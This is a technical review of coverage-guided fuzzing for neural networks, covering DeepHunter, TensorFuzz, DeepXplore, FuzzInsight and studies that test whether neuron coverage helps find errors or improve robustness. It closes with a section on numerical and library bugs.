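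White noise rarely resembles anything that happens to a real photograph. DeepHunter replaces it with changes that should preserve an image's meaning, so any change in the network's prediction counts as an error. Xie, Chen and colleagues describe eight transformations in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four change the geometry (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation).

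These changes can add up over many rounds. DeepHunter therefore applies at most one geometric transformation between a seed and its latest descendant, because its developers found that repeated geometric transformations tend to produce invalid images. It can change pixel values many times.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *DeepHunter* that up to 98% of the generated images kept the meaning of their seeds. An earlier abstract, in the conference programme, gave the figure as 98% without "up to", so 98% is probably the best case and not the average. Even if only 2% of the images are invalid, they can matter when errors are rare, because invalid images are more likely than valid ones to change a network's answer. For example, if all of the invalid images and 2% of the valid ones change the answer, about half of the reported errors are false.

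MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, has a security library with a fuzzer modelled on DeepHunter. The fuzzer's validity check uses two limits, 2% of the pixels and 20% of the brightness range, but the published code applies them the wrong way round. A sensible rule would allow large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. If more than 2% of the pixels have changed, the code accepts any change smaller than 256 brightness levels, which on an ordinary 8-bit image is every possible change. It applies the 20% limit, which is 51 levels, only when fewer pixels have changed. On a 28 × 28 digit, the check therefore accepts any alteration to 16 or more pixels, however large.

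### DeepHunter's loop and seed selection

Before fuzzing starts, DeepHunter runs the training data through the network and records how each neuron behaves. Four of its five coverage criteria (k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-k coverage) need this profile, but neuron coverage (NC) does not. A tester chooses one criterion for each run and can add others.

In TensorFuzz, an input that causes a failure can also join the corpus if its activations are new. DeepHunter saves failing inputs but doesn't add them to its queue. An input can join the queue only if the network still classifies it as before and it adds coverage. Xie and colleagues suggest keeping these passing inputs as regression tests to rerun whenever the developers update the network.

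Every step before the last in a chain of mutations is therefore one that the network handled correctly. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* shows a handwritten 3 that went through 14 steps before the network got it wrong. By then, dots surrounded the digit in a shape like a dotted rectangle or a zero. The DeepHunter team argue that simple random mutation would have great difficulty producing such an image. The example shows why it helps to build on earlier changes, but also how far an image can drift while each step looks harmless, since a person could reasonably hesitate over a 3 inside something that looks like a 0.

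DeepHunter's main seed-selection rule favours inputs that the fuzzer has seldom used. If g(s) is the number of times it has already mutated s, the selection probability is

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ while g(s) < (1 − pₘᵢₙ)γ, and P(s) = pₘᵢₙ after that.

The parameter γ sets how fast the probability falls, and pₘᵢₙ sets its minimum. With γ = 10 and pₘᵢₙ = 0.2, an unused input has P = 1, one mutated five times has P = 0.5, and one mutated eight or more times has P = 0.2. Old inputs always keep some chance of being selected, unlike in TensorFuzz, where they soon have almost none. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a later tool that also selects seeds by how often it has picked them before. The paper also criticizes random mutation for often producing useless tests that hardly raise coverage.

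### DeepHunter against TensorFuzz and DeepTest

Xie and colleagues compared seed-selection rules and coverage criteria on the digit classifier LeNet-4. Each run started from 500 correctly classified test images and lasted 2,000 iterations of about 0.24 seconds each, or about eight minutes.

| Seed selection | Coverage criterion | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom-used first | NC | 2,096 |
| Uniform | NC | 2,030 |
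| TensorFuzz's rule | NC | 680 |
| DeepTest's rule | NC | 677 |
| Seldom-used first | Top-k coverage | 2,032 |
| Seldom-used first | Strong activation | 1,858 |
| Seldom-used first | Boundary | 1,743 |
| Seldom-used first | k-multisection | 1,124 |
| Random testing | None | 390 |

The rows for TensorFuzz and DeepTest use only those tools' rules for picking seeds, both of which favour recent inputs, inside DeepHunter with NC as the criterion. The experiment didn't use TensorFuzz's own distance measure. It is therefore a good test of seed selection, but weak evidence that DeepHunter as a whole found three times as many errors as TensorFuzz.

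Uniform selection found 97% as many errors as DeepHunter's rule. Nearly all of DeepHunter's advantage over the recent-first rules therefore came from not concentrating on recent inputs, and counting how often the fuzzer had used each input added little. The recent-first rules would probably have done better with a finer criterion than NC. Once the tests have activated most of the neurons they can reach, few new inputs join the queue, and a rule that favours the newest inputs keeps selecting the same ones.

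On LeNet-4, NC-guided fuzzing found five times as many errors as random testing, which is puzzling because it spends much of its time mutating the original images. LeNet-4 has fewer neurons than LeNet-5, which has 268, so an NC-guided run can add at most a couple of hundred inputs to its 500 seeds, and probably adds far fewer. Either mutating those few extra inputs exposed errors at a much higher rate, or the two modes differed in something besides the coverage check.

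The most fine-grained criterion in the table, k-multisection coverage, led to the fewest errors of the five. Random testing reached higher k-multisection coverage than the recent-first rules from TensorFuzz and DeepTest on both LeNet-4 and ResNet-20, a classifier of small colour photographs. This result surprised Xie and colleagues.

DeepHunter's developers also tested quantized networks. According to the abstract in the conference programme, DeepHunter, when guided by criteria that reward activations outside the training range, captured four times as many defects as TensorFuzz in MobileNet, a small photograph classifier designed for phones. The published paper's abstract gives no number, stating only that DeepHunter "is useful to capture defects" during quantization. The ratio is weak evidence without the counts, since it could mean 4 defects against 1 or 4,000 against 1,000.

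Results also depend on how many seeds a run starts with. *Time cost of seed selection*, an online supplement to a study of how to choose initial seeds, reports runs of 5,000 iterations that started from 100 to 5,000 images. Coverage rose with the number of seeds up to about 500, then levelled off. When k-multisection coverage guided the search, the number of distinct errors kept rising with more seeds, though only slowly for TensorFuzz and random testing. With neuron coverage, the number of errors was roughly stable for DeepHunter and random testing but fluctuated or fell for TensorFuzz. A comparison based on a single set of 500 seeds could therefore give different results with another set.

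### How many seeds a fuzzer uses

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) directly measured how many seeds contribute to the results. It tested 84 setups, combining three seed-selection rules with seven coverage criteria on four image datasets: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100). Each run started from every test image that the network classified correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 of them, and lasted 15,000 iterations. The transformations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness, with no fixed limit on the size of the change.

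The share of initial seeds that led to at least one misclassified image averaged 7.0% under TensorFuzz's seed-selection rule, 64.6% under DeepHunter's and 77.6% under a new rule, Equalized Sampling. The new rule takes the next seed from the queue and skips any that the fuzzer has already used more than 100 times.

The low figure for TensorFuzz is largely a result of how inputs are selected. The version used by Vekariya and colleagues picks at random from six inputs, the five newest in the queue and one from anywhere in it, instead of using the exponential formula from 2018. Only about a sixth of the picks, or 2,500 out of 15,000, can come from the queue as a whole, and some of those will be repeats or altered images. On SVHN, even 2,500 different seeds would be only 10% of the total, and the measured share was below 4.1%.

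The length of the runs may also explain why the other two rules did about equally well on SVHN, with 48.1% for DeepHunter's and 48.8% for Equalized Sampling. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage. But if each iteration picks one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds, and picking at random, with repeats allowed, would reach about 46%. Longer runs would show whether the seeds or the number of iterations limited the two rules.

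The same calculation makes it unclear why Equalized Sampling works. With 15,000 picks and at least 7,400 seeds, the average seed gets about two picks at most, so a limit of 100 should seldom apply. The share of seeds used changed by only about one percentage point when the limit was varied from 50 to 250. Vekariya and colleagues take this to mean that having some limit matters more than its exact value, but most of the gain may instead come from going through the queue in order. Their results can't settle this because they didn't include uniform selection, which had come very close to DeepHunter's rule in the LeNet-4 experiment.

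### Running time and the choice of criterion

The criteria differed greatly in running time. The fastest was latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which measures how far an image's activation vector in one layer lies from the average training vector of its true class. Two versions of surprise, which measures distance from the training data, took only slightly longer. The table gives the average running time over the four datasets and the coverage that the misclassified images from each CIFAR-100 run achieved.

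| Criterion guiding the run | Average time | NC of the failures | k-multisection coverage of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 2 h 8 min | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Surprise, likelihood version | 2 h 28 min | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis version | 2 h 32 min | 62.4% | 75.4% |
| NC | 18 h 35 min | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,500 | 52 h 29 min | 63.7% | 75.8% |

The k-multisection run on CIFAR-100 alone took six and a half days. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to checking 1,500 sections for every neuron, but slow code may account for part of the time, as it did in the programs that Yuan and colleagues rewrote.

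The coverage figures are much closer together than the running times. The failures from the NC-guided run had lower NC than those from the LSCD-guided run, as they did on the other three datasets. This gives a developer little reason to spend 18 hours on a run when two hours produce failures that exercise the network at least as widely. The comparison leaves out the passing images that stayed in the queue, so it doesn't prove that guiding a fuzzer by NC fails to raise NC.

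The criteria that need less computation also work differently in these experiments. With NC or k-multisection coverage, the fuzzer keeps an image if it exercises something that no earlier image did, whereas with LSCD it keeps an image that lies farther from the centre of its class than its parent did. An image at distance 4 whose parent was at distance 3 qualifies, even if a thousand earlier images had almost the same activations. The fuzzer therefore moves away from familiar data instead of recording what it has already tested. Having no growing record to search or update also explains part of the saving in computation. This approach is closer to the gradient methods than to AFL, although the fuzzer finds more distant images by trial and error.

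### Retraining on the failures

Vekariya and colleagues then retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with other criteria. Retraining raised average accuracy on those test images from 2.8% to 80.4%, with final accuracy ranging from 68.6% on SVHN to 89.4% on MNIST. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by more than three points.

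The starting figure is close to zero because the fuzzer saves an image only when the network gets it wrong. The "baseline" is the same network before retraining. The experiment had no comparison network retrained on the same number of images that had random fog, blur and brightness changes but were picked without regard to coverage. Training on altered images normally helps a network handle similar alterations, so the gain of 77.5 points doesn't show that coverage guidance contributed anything. The much smaller retraining experiment by Pei and colleagues did include a comparison with randomly selected images.

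A second problem with the data is that the seeds were the original test images, so Vekariya and colleagues retrained the networks on altered versions of the images they later used for testing. The failures from the other criteria came from the same pool of seeds. A network trained on a correctly labelled foggy version of a particular traffic sign has an advantage on both the clear version and a blurred one. That could account for some of the improvement on failures and for the rise in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100. Setting aside some seeds for testing, along with all the images made from them, would have avoided the problem.

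The seed-selection rule made a large difference to the retrained networks, while the criterion that guided the fuzzer made little. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling improved accuracy on failures by 6.65 points more than DeepHunter's rule and by 60.1 points more than TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the failures found with TensorFuzz's rule also lowered accuracy on the original test images by 21 points on average, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that a varied set of seeds makes better training data. This is plausible, because a network learns little about other photographs from thousands of versions of the same few hundred. But the shared seeds would produce the same pattern, because a rule that uses more of the test images also exposes the network to more of the images it is later tested on.

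## Did coverage guidance help find errors?

Coverage could help a tester in three ways. Test suites that expose more errors might have higher coverage, which would let the tester compare suites without labels. A search guided by coverage might find more errors than the same search without that guidance. Or high coverage might be a sign of a good network, particularly once developers have retrained it on the tests.

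Several studies of image classifiers looked for a link between coverage and the quality of the network, and none found one that a developer could rely on. The evidence is less clear on whether coverage helps a search find errors, because few experiments ran the same search without coverage guidance.

### DeepXplore with and without its coverage term

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with and without coverage guidance on 2,000 random MNIST test images, setting the weight on coverage (λ₂) to 1 in one case and 0 in the other. They ran the comparison three times.

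| Run | NC, without and with the term | Average distance from the seed | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4%; 70.6% | 237.9; 283.3 | 871; 776 |
| 2 | 66.7%; 67.8% | 194.6; 253.2 | 789; 680 |
| 3 | 68.9%; 70.2% | 170.8; 182.7 | 734; 658 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage (NC) by 1.2 percentage points on average, which is about three neurons in LeNet-5, the largest of the digit readers. It increased the average distance from the seed by 19% and cut the number of differences found by 12%, from 2,394 to 2,114.

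Pei and colleagues count this as a success because they added the coverage term to make the differences more varied, not more numerous. They argue that a raw count means little for images, since a tester can make tiny changes to one difference-inducing image to produce many more. That is a good reason to distrust counts in general, but DeepXplore moves to the next seed after finding one difference, so the lower counts here probably mean that the search failed on more seeds.

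DeepXplore's measure of variety is also weak. It adds up the absolute changes to each image's pixels and averages the totals across images. DeepXplore could change only the lighting in this experiment, so each total is roughly the change in brightness times the 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change in brightness was about 0.26 without the coverage term and 0.31 with it. The term therefore led to larger changes in brightness, which doesn't show that the errors were more varied. Two identical images would both score high if they were much brighter than their seed. Counting the different wrong answers for each seed, as Lee and colleagues did later, comes closer to measuring variety.

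### Adding a coverage term to adversarial attacks

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale. They ran the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, with different weights on coverage, on six image classifiers and two steering networks. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They checked whether suites with higher NC contained more errors.

Two attacks, eight networks and four NC thresholds gave 64 correlations between NC and the error rate. Of these, 33 were negative, 23 were positive and the rest were undefined. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher). Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising NC makes it harder to find errors. The attacks succeeded less often as the weight on coverage rose, which supports this conclusion better than the correlations do. Averaged over the networks, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight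 combinations of attack and threshold, which suggests no relationship.

A cutoff of 0.7 is also strict. For ResNet56, which classifies small photographs, the correlations at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 were between 0.52 and 0.59 under both attacks, which could be useful in practice. But a tester can't tell in advance which networks will behave like this. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack with a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was −0.23 for one digit classifier and 0.76 for another with a similar design.

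If the purpose of coverage is variety, fewer errors might be an acceptable price. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. If a share pₖ of the answers fall in class k and there are C classes, the score is

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log C.

The score is 1 when the network predicts every class equally often and 0 when it predicts the same class every time. Neuron coverage (NC) had a strong positive correlation with this score in only 3 of 64 cases.

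Harel-Canada and colleagues also found one way NC can reduce variety. In MNIST, images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. When the researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise NC, coverage rose by about 40%, and the network then classified 45% of the images as 8s. Making an image look more like an 8 to the network was an easy way to activate more neurons.

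The average correlation between neuron coverage (NC) and how evenly the network's answers were spread across classes was positive for all eight combinations of attack and threshold, from 0.01 to 0.35. This is weak evidence in favour of coverage, because failed attacks can raise the evenness score. Every suite began with equal numbers of images from each class, so if an attack changed none of the answers, an accurate network would score close to 1. Raising NC may have kept the answers even simply by making the attacks fail more often. Measuring evenness only among the wrong answers would have avoided this problem.

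The altered images also tended to look less natural as NC rose. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image classifier extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means that the altered images are closer to real ones. The average correlation between NC and FID was positive for every combination of attack and threshold, from 0.08 to 0.53. One suite had an NC of 0.29 and an FID of 0.10, while another had an NC of 0.33 and an FID of 2.96. This could be worse for a tester than finding fewer errors, because a wrong answer on an unrecognizable image isn't evidence of a bug.

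Harel-Canada and colleagues also question the goal of maximizing NC. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image with both would activate both neurons, so adding an image with only a stop sign wouldn't increase NC, even though the network might fail on it. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, but just one of them is enough to reach full NC. They advise against making NC the main objective, though they don't claim it is useless, and suggest also aiming for natural images and varied answers.

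### Random fuzzers and their baselines

Coverage looks better in experiments with random mutation. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz both beat random search there, but it isn't clear how much of their advantage came from coverage. The most favourable result comes from ADAPT, which found more errors than random neuron selection did, suggesting that coverage can help choose neurons. However, both methods kept images that added coverage, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have found without any coverage guidance. An ordinary attack such as PGD, restarted many times from each image, would have been a useful comparison.

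In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage-based tools with PGD and Carlini-Wagner on eight networks and three datasets. They found that coverage can guide a search to adversarial examples, but that effective adversarial examples don't necessarily raise coverage. The coverage-based tools also usually made larger, visible changes to the inputs.

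*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated part of this work with a larger network and a fourth dataset, of satellite images. It compared DeepHunter with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient's entries. The gradient attacks caused errors significantly more often (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 0.1% of the time).

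This advice is useful to someone who has access to the weights and wants to find as many errors as possible. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether coverage helps, because the methods also differ in how they change images. A gradient attack computes a direction that increases the error, while DeepHunter tries random changes, so the gradient attack should find more errors whether or not coverage helps DeepHunter. The missing comparison is between DeepHunter and a version that uses the same mutations, limits and number of attempts but chooses at random which images to keep.

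### Whether the two methods find different errors

Xie and colleagues, who proposed the path-based criterion NPC, object to treating testing and adversarial attacks as competing methods. They argue that an attack usually produces similar adversarial examples from a given input, whereas coverage guidance can lead to errors that arise in different ways inside the network. If so, a coverage-guided tool could be valuable even if it finds fewer errors than an attack does.

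Retraining experiments offer some support for this. When Yan and colleagues retrained networks on images from coverage-based tools, the networks handled such images better but did not resist PGD any better. Retraining on PGD's examples helped against PGD but not against the coverage-based tools. Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient-based retraining doesn't repair the errors DeepHunter finds, and in their tests it made the networks less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024).

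Yan and colleagues suggested that the reason was DeepHunter's wider range of changes, since PGD can't rotate or blur an image. Yang and colleagues tested this with two restricted versions of DeepHunter. One could only add noise or change contrast, brightness and individual pixels. The other could only move, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image. Gradient-based retraining helped no more against the first version than against the second. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different defects even when they use the same kind of transformation.

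But DeepHunter and the gradient attacks still changed images differently. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the gradient attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, making some brighter and others darker. DeepHunter's brightness change moves all the pixels in the same direction and can be much larger. Training a network to resist small, separate changes does little to prepare it for an image that is 60 levels brighter throughout. So DeepHunter may find different errors because it mutates images differently. If so, random mutation without coverage guidance would find them too.

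Yang and colleagues also found that retraining lowered accuracy on ordinary images, whichever method supplied the extra training data (p = 0.002).

### Whether suites with more errors score higher

Early support for the finer criteria came from adding adversarial examples to a test suite. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found that this tended to increase most of DeepGauge's measures. A rise alone isn't very informative, because adding images can never lower those measures. An experiment has to compare suites of the same size to show that errors matter.

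According to Xie and colleagues, Li and colleagues tested suites of natural images and found that the existing criteria couldn't distinguish suites with different error rates. Li and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the criteria divide into regions, while natural images are very sparse in it. If nearly every region contains adversarial examples, an attack could have found errors in the old regions, so reaching a new one isn't what makes the search succeed. For natural errors, there are too few images to tell which regions are risky. LeNet-5, for instance, misclassifies only about 104 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

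Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they introduced NPC. They took suites of 1,000 ordinary test images and replaced 1% to 10% of the images with errors. In some tests the errors were natural images that the network misclassified, and in others they were adversarial examples made with PGD. They repeated this five times for each of five networks and averaged the results.

The two versions of NPC rose most consistently as errors replaced ordinary images. NC and k-multisection coverage also rose with natural errors, which conflicts with the result from Li and colleagues. Both were less reliable with adversarial examples, and k-multisection coverage fell on three networks. Xie and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may push activations outside the training range, where k-multisection coverage doesn't count them, so replacing an ordinary image can remove more covered sections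 than it adds. Boundary coverage was the least stable.

These results don't show how large the increases were, because Xie and colleagues divided each change by the gap between the largest and smallest changes for that criterion. On this scale, a criterion that rises from 70.0% to 70.1% looks the same as one that rises from 40% to 60%. The first criterion would be useless for comparing two real test suites, since a slightly different selection of images could easily change coverage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

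Natural errors are also often unusual images, such as badly written digits, so coverage may have risen because the images were unusual and not because the network misclassified them. Separating these explanations would require replacing some ordinary images with correctly classified ones that are as unusual as the errors. If coverage rose by as much, it would be a measure of the suite's variety and not of how many errors it contains.

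### Coverage and the robustness of 100 networks

Developers care most about whether testing leads to a better network. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested for this correlation in 100 networks, using more than 6,100 GPU hours. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on each method's adversarial examples. This gave them 75 retrained networks to compare with the 25 originals.

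They measured robustness in two ways. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. The CLEVER score estimates how far an image can move before any change could flip the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. To compare these with coverage, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks. Without ties, it is

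τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs.

The τ between NC and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. A τ of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 64% of pairs. NC did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Among the other criteria, only strong activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and limited to CIFAR-10.

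This comparison is a poor test of coverage because every network for a given dataset processed the same test images, so none was tested more thoroughly than another in the ordinary sense. Differences in coverage came from the networks themselves, such as how many neurons they had and how often those neurons were active. Similarly, if two different programs ran the same tests, comparing their line coverage wouldn't show which had fewer bugs. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that testing a network more thoroughly makes it less robust.

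In a more relevant comparison, Dong and colleagues retrained networks on adversarial examples, then measured how much the examples had added to the test suite's coverage and how much the networks' robustness had changed. They found no correlation between the two for any coverage criterion, except a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER robustness scores on CIFAR-10. They suggest that retraining is too unpredictable for a simple link, since it may change a network in many ways, whereas fixing a bug leaves the rest of a program the same. The examples all came from adversarial attacks, though, so the study didn't test whether a coverage-guided search would have found better training data.

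### Retraining on inputs that add coverage

Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by building training sets with steadily increasing coverage. As Yang and colleagues describe the procedure, it works as follows:

1. Split the training images into several groups.
2. Alter the images in the first group at random with DeepHunter's transformations.
3. Keep an altered image if the network misclassifies it and it raises coverage.
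4. Add the images kept to the training data, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next group.
5. Retrain the original network separately on each of the growing training sets, and measure how well each new network withstands adversarial examples.

Quality did not improve at every stage in either the original study or the replication, as it would have if more coverage always produced a better network. But this is a demanding test because training is partly random. If each of five stages had an 80% chance of improving the network, all five would improve it only 33% of the time. An upward trend with an occasional setback would still be useful to a developer.

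Yang and colleagues used one fuzzer to collect misclassified images that raised coverage and others that didn't, then retrained networks on each kind. They found no significant difference across eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This is the most direct evidence on whether coverage identifies useful training data, because the images in both groups were errors produced by the same kinds of mutation.

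The experiment used few networks, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also tested only what happens after the fuzzer has found the errors, and couldn't detect whether keeping images that raise coverage had helped the fuzzer find more of them.

### A test on person detection

Most of these studies used small images of single objects. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested a harder task, finding people in photographs of crowds. They scored the detector YOLOv3 by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct.

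Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained the detector on 10,000 photographs and kept 5,000 others for finding bugs. An altered photograph counted as a bug if the detector's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered photograph also had to have higher coverage than the original. The researchers then retrained the detector on the 10,000 photographs plus the bugs. The table shows the average improvement in the detector's score as a percentage of its score before retraining.

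| Bugs used for retraining | Coverage had to rise? | Ordinary photographs | Adversarial photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes, such as brightness and cropping | Yes | 26.3% | 60.3% | 36.7% |
| Natural changes | No | 25.9% | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial changes | Yes | 26.4% | 63.5% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial changes | No | 27.2% | 67.2% | 36.4% |

The detector improved slightly more without the coverage condition in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that the condition was harmful. Each "No" row is based on only two networks, and the two retrained on natural changes improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on adversarial photographs. That ten-point gap is much larger than any difference between the rows with and without coverage.

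A fuzzer compares each new input with all earlier tests, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues also departed from this by comparing each altered photograph only with its own original. A change that activated the same extra neurons every time would therefore always pass. Their experiment shows that requiring retraining data to activate more neurons isn't useful, but they didn't test whether it would be useful to require neurons that no earlier test had activated.

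The way the bugs were chosen probably explains little of the large improvement in every row. All the retrained networks learned from extra photographs that the first network had never seen, which would normally help a detector. A network retrained on the same number of unaltered photographs would have shown how much the extra photographs helped.

### Criteria designed after these criticisms

Many of the negative results concern NC and the DeepGauge measures, so the idea of coverage may be sound even if these early measures were crude. Xie and colleagues take this view and argue that coverage should follow the neurons that matter for a decision, as NPC does.

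They first checked that these neurons matter. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they selected about 13% of the neurons in each layer for each image. Setting the outputs of these neurons to zero changed the network's answer on every training image, while setting all the other neurons to zero changed it on only 1.5%. This is good evidence that the path contains the neurons behind a decision, but an unusual path can still lead to a correct answer.

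Xie and colleagues measured whether suites with higher NPC coverage also had more evenly spread answers, using the software and evenness score from Harel-Canada and colleagues. In suites of 100 images, the average correlations for the two versions of NPC were 0.60 and 0.61, compared with 0.30 for an earlier criterion based on important neurons in a single layer. The correlations were stronger in suites of 500 images. Some correlations in the smaller suites were negative, because images that all received the same answer could still follow different paths through the network.

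Part of this correlation probably comes from how NPC is computed. NPC groups the paths from the training data separately for each predicted class, so a test suite that produces more predicted classes can reach more groups. The evenness score still rewards failed attacks. Xie and colleagues didn't use NPC to guide a search in these experiments, so the results don't show whether it would help a fuzzer find errors.

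NLC, the layer-based criterion from Yuan and colleagues, performed strongly in its developers' own experiments. In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues question how the developers decided which test suites were better. Researchers judge a coverage criterion by ranking test suites from worse to better and checking whether the criterion ranks them the same way, so the result depends on how good their own ranking is. If they assume, for example, that images from ten classes make a better suite than images from one, a criterion could score perfectly by detecting how many classes a suite contains, without being any better at finding errors.

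## What kinds of bugs the tools found

Most of the failures these tools report are wrong answers on inputs near a network's decision boundary. Far fewer come from mistakes in code or arithmetic, but those are easier to explain and fix. Some reports are false alarms, because altering the input changed its correct answer or left it without one.

### Wrong answers near a decision boundary

The DAVE-2 network turned towards the guardrail on the darker road image because the weights learned in training gave the wrong steering angle, not because of a bug in the code. The same is true of nearly all the differences that DeepXplore found, so a developer has no faulty line of code to look for.

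It is also unclear how many separate faults these differences represent. The nine image networks account for 15,325 of DeepXplore's 24,470 differences, and DeepXplore produced all 15,325 by brightening or darkening pictures. If each network's only weakness is that its answer depends too much on brightness, these differences come from nine faults.

In one example from Pei and colleagues, DeepXplore made a detector classify a malicious Android app as benign by adding two content providers, which are components that share data with other apps, and a permission to make phone calls. A malicious PDF passed after DeepXplore raised its size feature from 1 to 34, its number of actions from 0 to 21 and its number of object endings from 1 to 20. DeepXplore edits the list of features, not the file itself, so an attacker would still have to build a working PDF with those values.

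Suppose a detector gives an app 5 points for malicious code, subtracts 1 point for each harmless-looking manifest entry, and reports malware when the total is above zero. Any five such entries are enough to hide the code. With 100 entries to choose from, there are about 75 million ways to pick five, and each gives a different difference-inducing input. They all have the same cause, which is that harmless-looking entries can offset the points for malicious code. Preventing added entries from lowering the score would remove all 75 million, but the detector might be less accurate on ordinary apps because it couldn't treat any entry as a sign that an app is harmless.

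A useful way to count faults would be to treat as one fault all the failures that a single change to the training data or the design removes. This would take much more work than counting inputs. Pei and colleagues attribute differences between networks to training data, architecture and training settings in general, but trace failures to a specific cause only in an experiment with deliberately mislabelled images.

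### Broken loss functions

Odena and Goodfellow planted the numerical fault in their 2018 experiment themselves. The 2019 version of their paper, written with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, reports broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. For this work, Odena and Goodfellow combined fuzzing with property-based testing, in which the tester states a property that a function should always have and the system generates inputs to check it. They also used the method while making TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, run faster. A natural property to check there is that the new code gives the same output as the old.

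Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, shows how such a fault can stay hidden. For one image it is

−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose that there are two classes with scores of 110 and 0, and the first is correct. The probability of the second class is about e⁻¹¹⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as 0. The loss then includes the product 0 × log 0. The computer evaluates log 0 as minus infinity, and 0 times infinity is NaN.

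The network has classified this image correctly and with great confidence, yet its loss is NaN. During training, the next update can then turn the weights into NaN as well. The fault matters less after deployment, because a classifier doesn't need to compute its loss to make predictions. A safer program subtracts the largest score from all the scores, then computes the logarithm of each probability directly from the results as zₖ − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which gives the correct loss of 0. Ordinary test images may never produce scores 110 apart, so a fuzzer that pushes scores to extremes is useful here.

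Odena and Goodfellow doubted that gradients would help find numerical errors, but later tools use them by targeting the operation that fails instead of the final output. For example, log p fails at p = 0, so a tool can follow the gradient that lowers p. According to *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025), an earlier tool called GRIST does this using handwritten conditions for when an operation fails. The 2025 tool generates these conditions automatically, and it can detect some wrong results that are neither NaN nor infinite.

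Numerical defects occur in real projects. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) uses a benchmark of 63 real programs that contain 79 of them. Its tool, RANUM, also suggests repairs, which limit the range of values that can reach a dangerous operation. A developer can see why such a repair works, which isn't possible with a change to thousands of weights.

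### Faults in libraries and compilers

Researchers have also used differential testing on the libraries that run neural networks. The tool in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023) checks whether different ways of computing the same function or gradient agree. For instance, it can compare the gradient a library computes using the chain rule with an estimate made by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect. Developers confirmed 144 of the bugs it found. One was a wrong gradient in rrelu, PyTorch's randomized version of ReLU. PyTorch's developers gave this bug high priority and fixed it immediately.

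The developers rejected only six reports. Three of the discrepancies came from using low-precision numbers, two from deliberate choices that keep calculations stable, and one from a point where the function has no derivative. *Muffin* (2022), which compares libraries with each other, counts a discrepancy similar to the last one as a bug. The Theano library returned a different gradient from two other libraries for ReLU at an input of exactly 0. But ReLU has a slope of 0 on one side of that point and 1 on the other, so the gradient there has no single correct value. The disagreement still matters to someone who moves a network between libraries and expects training to go the same way.

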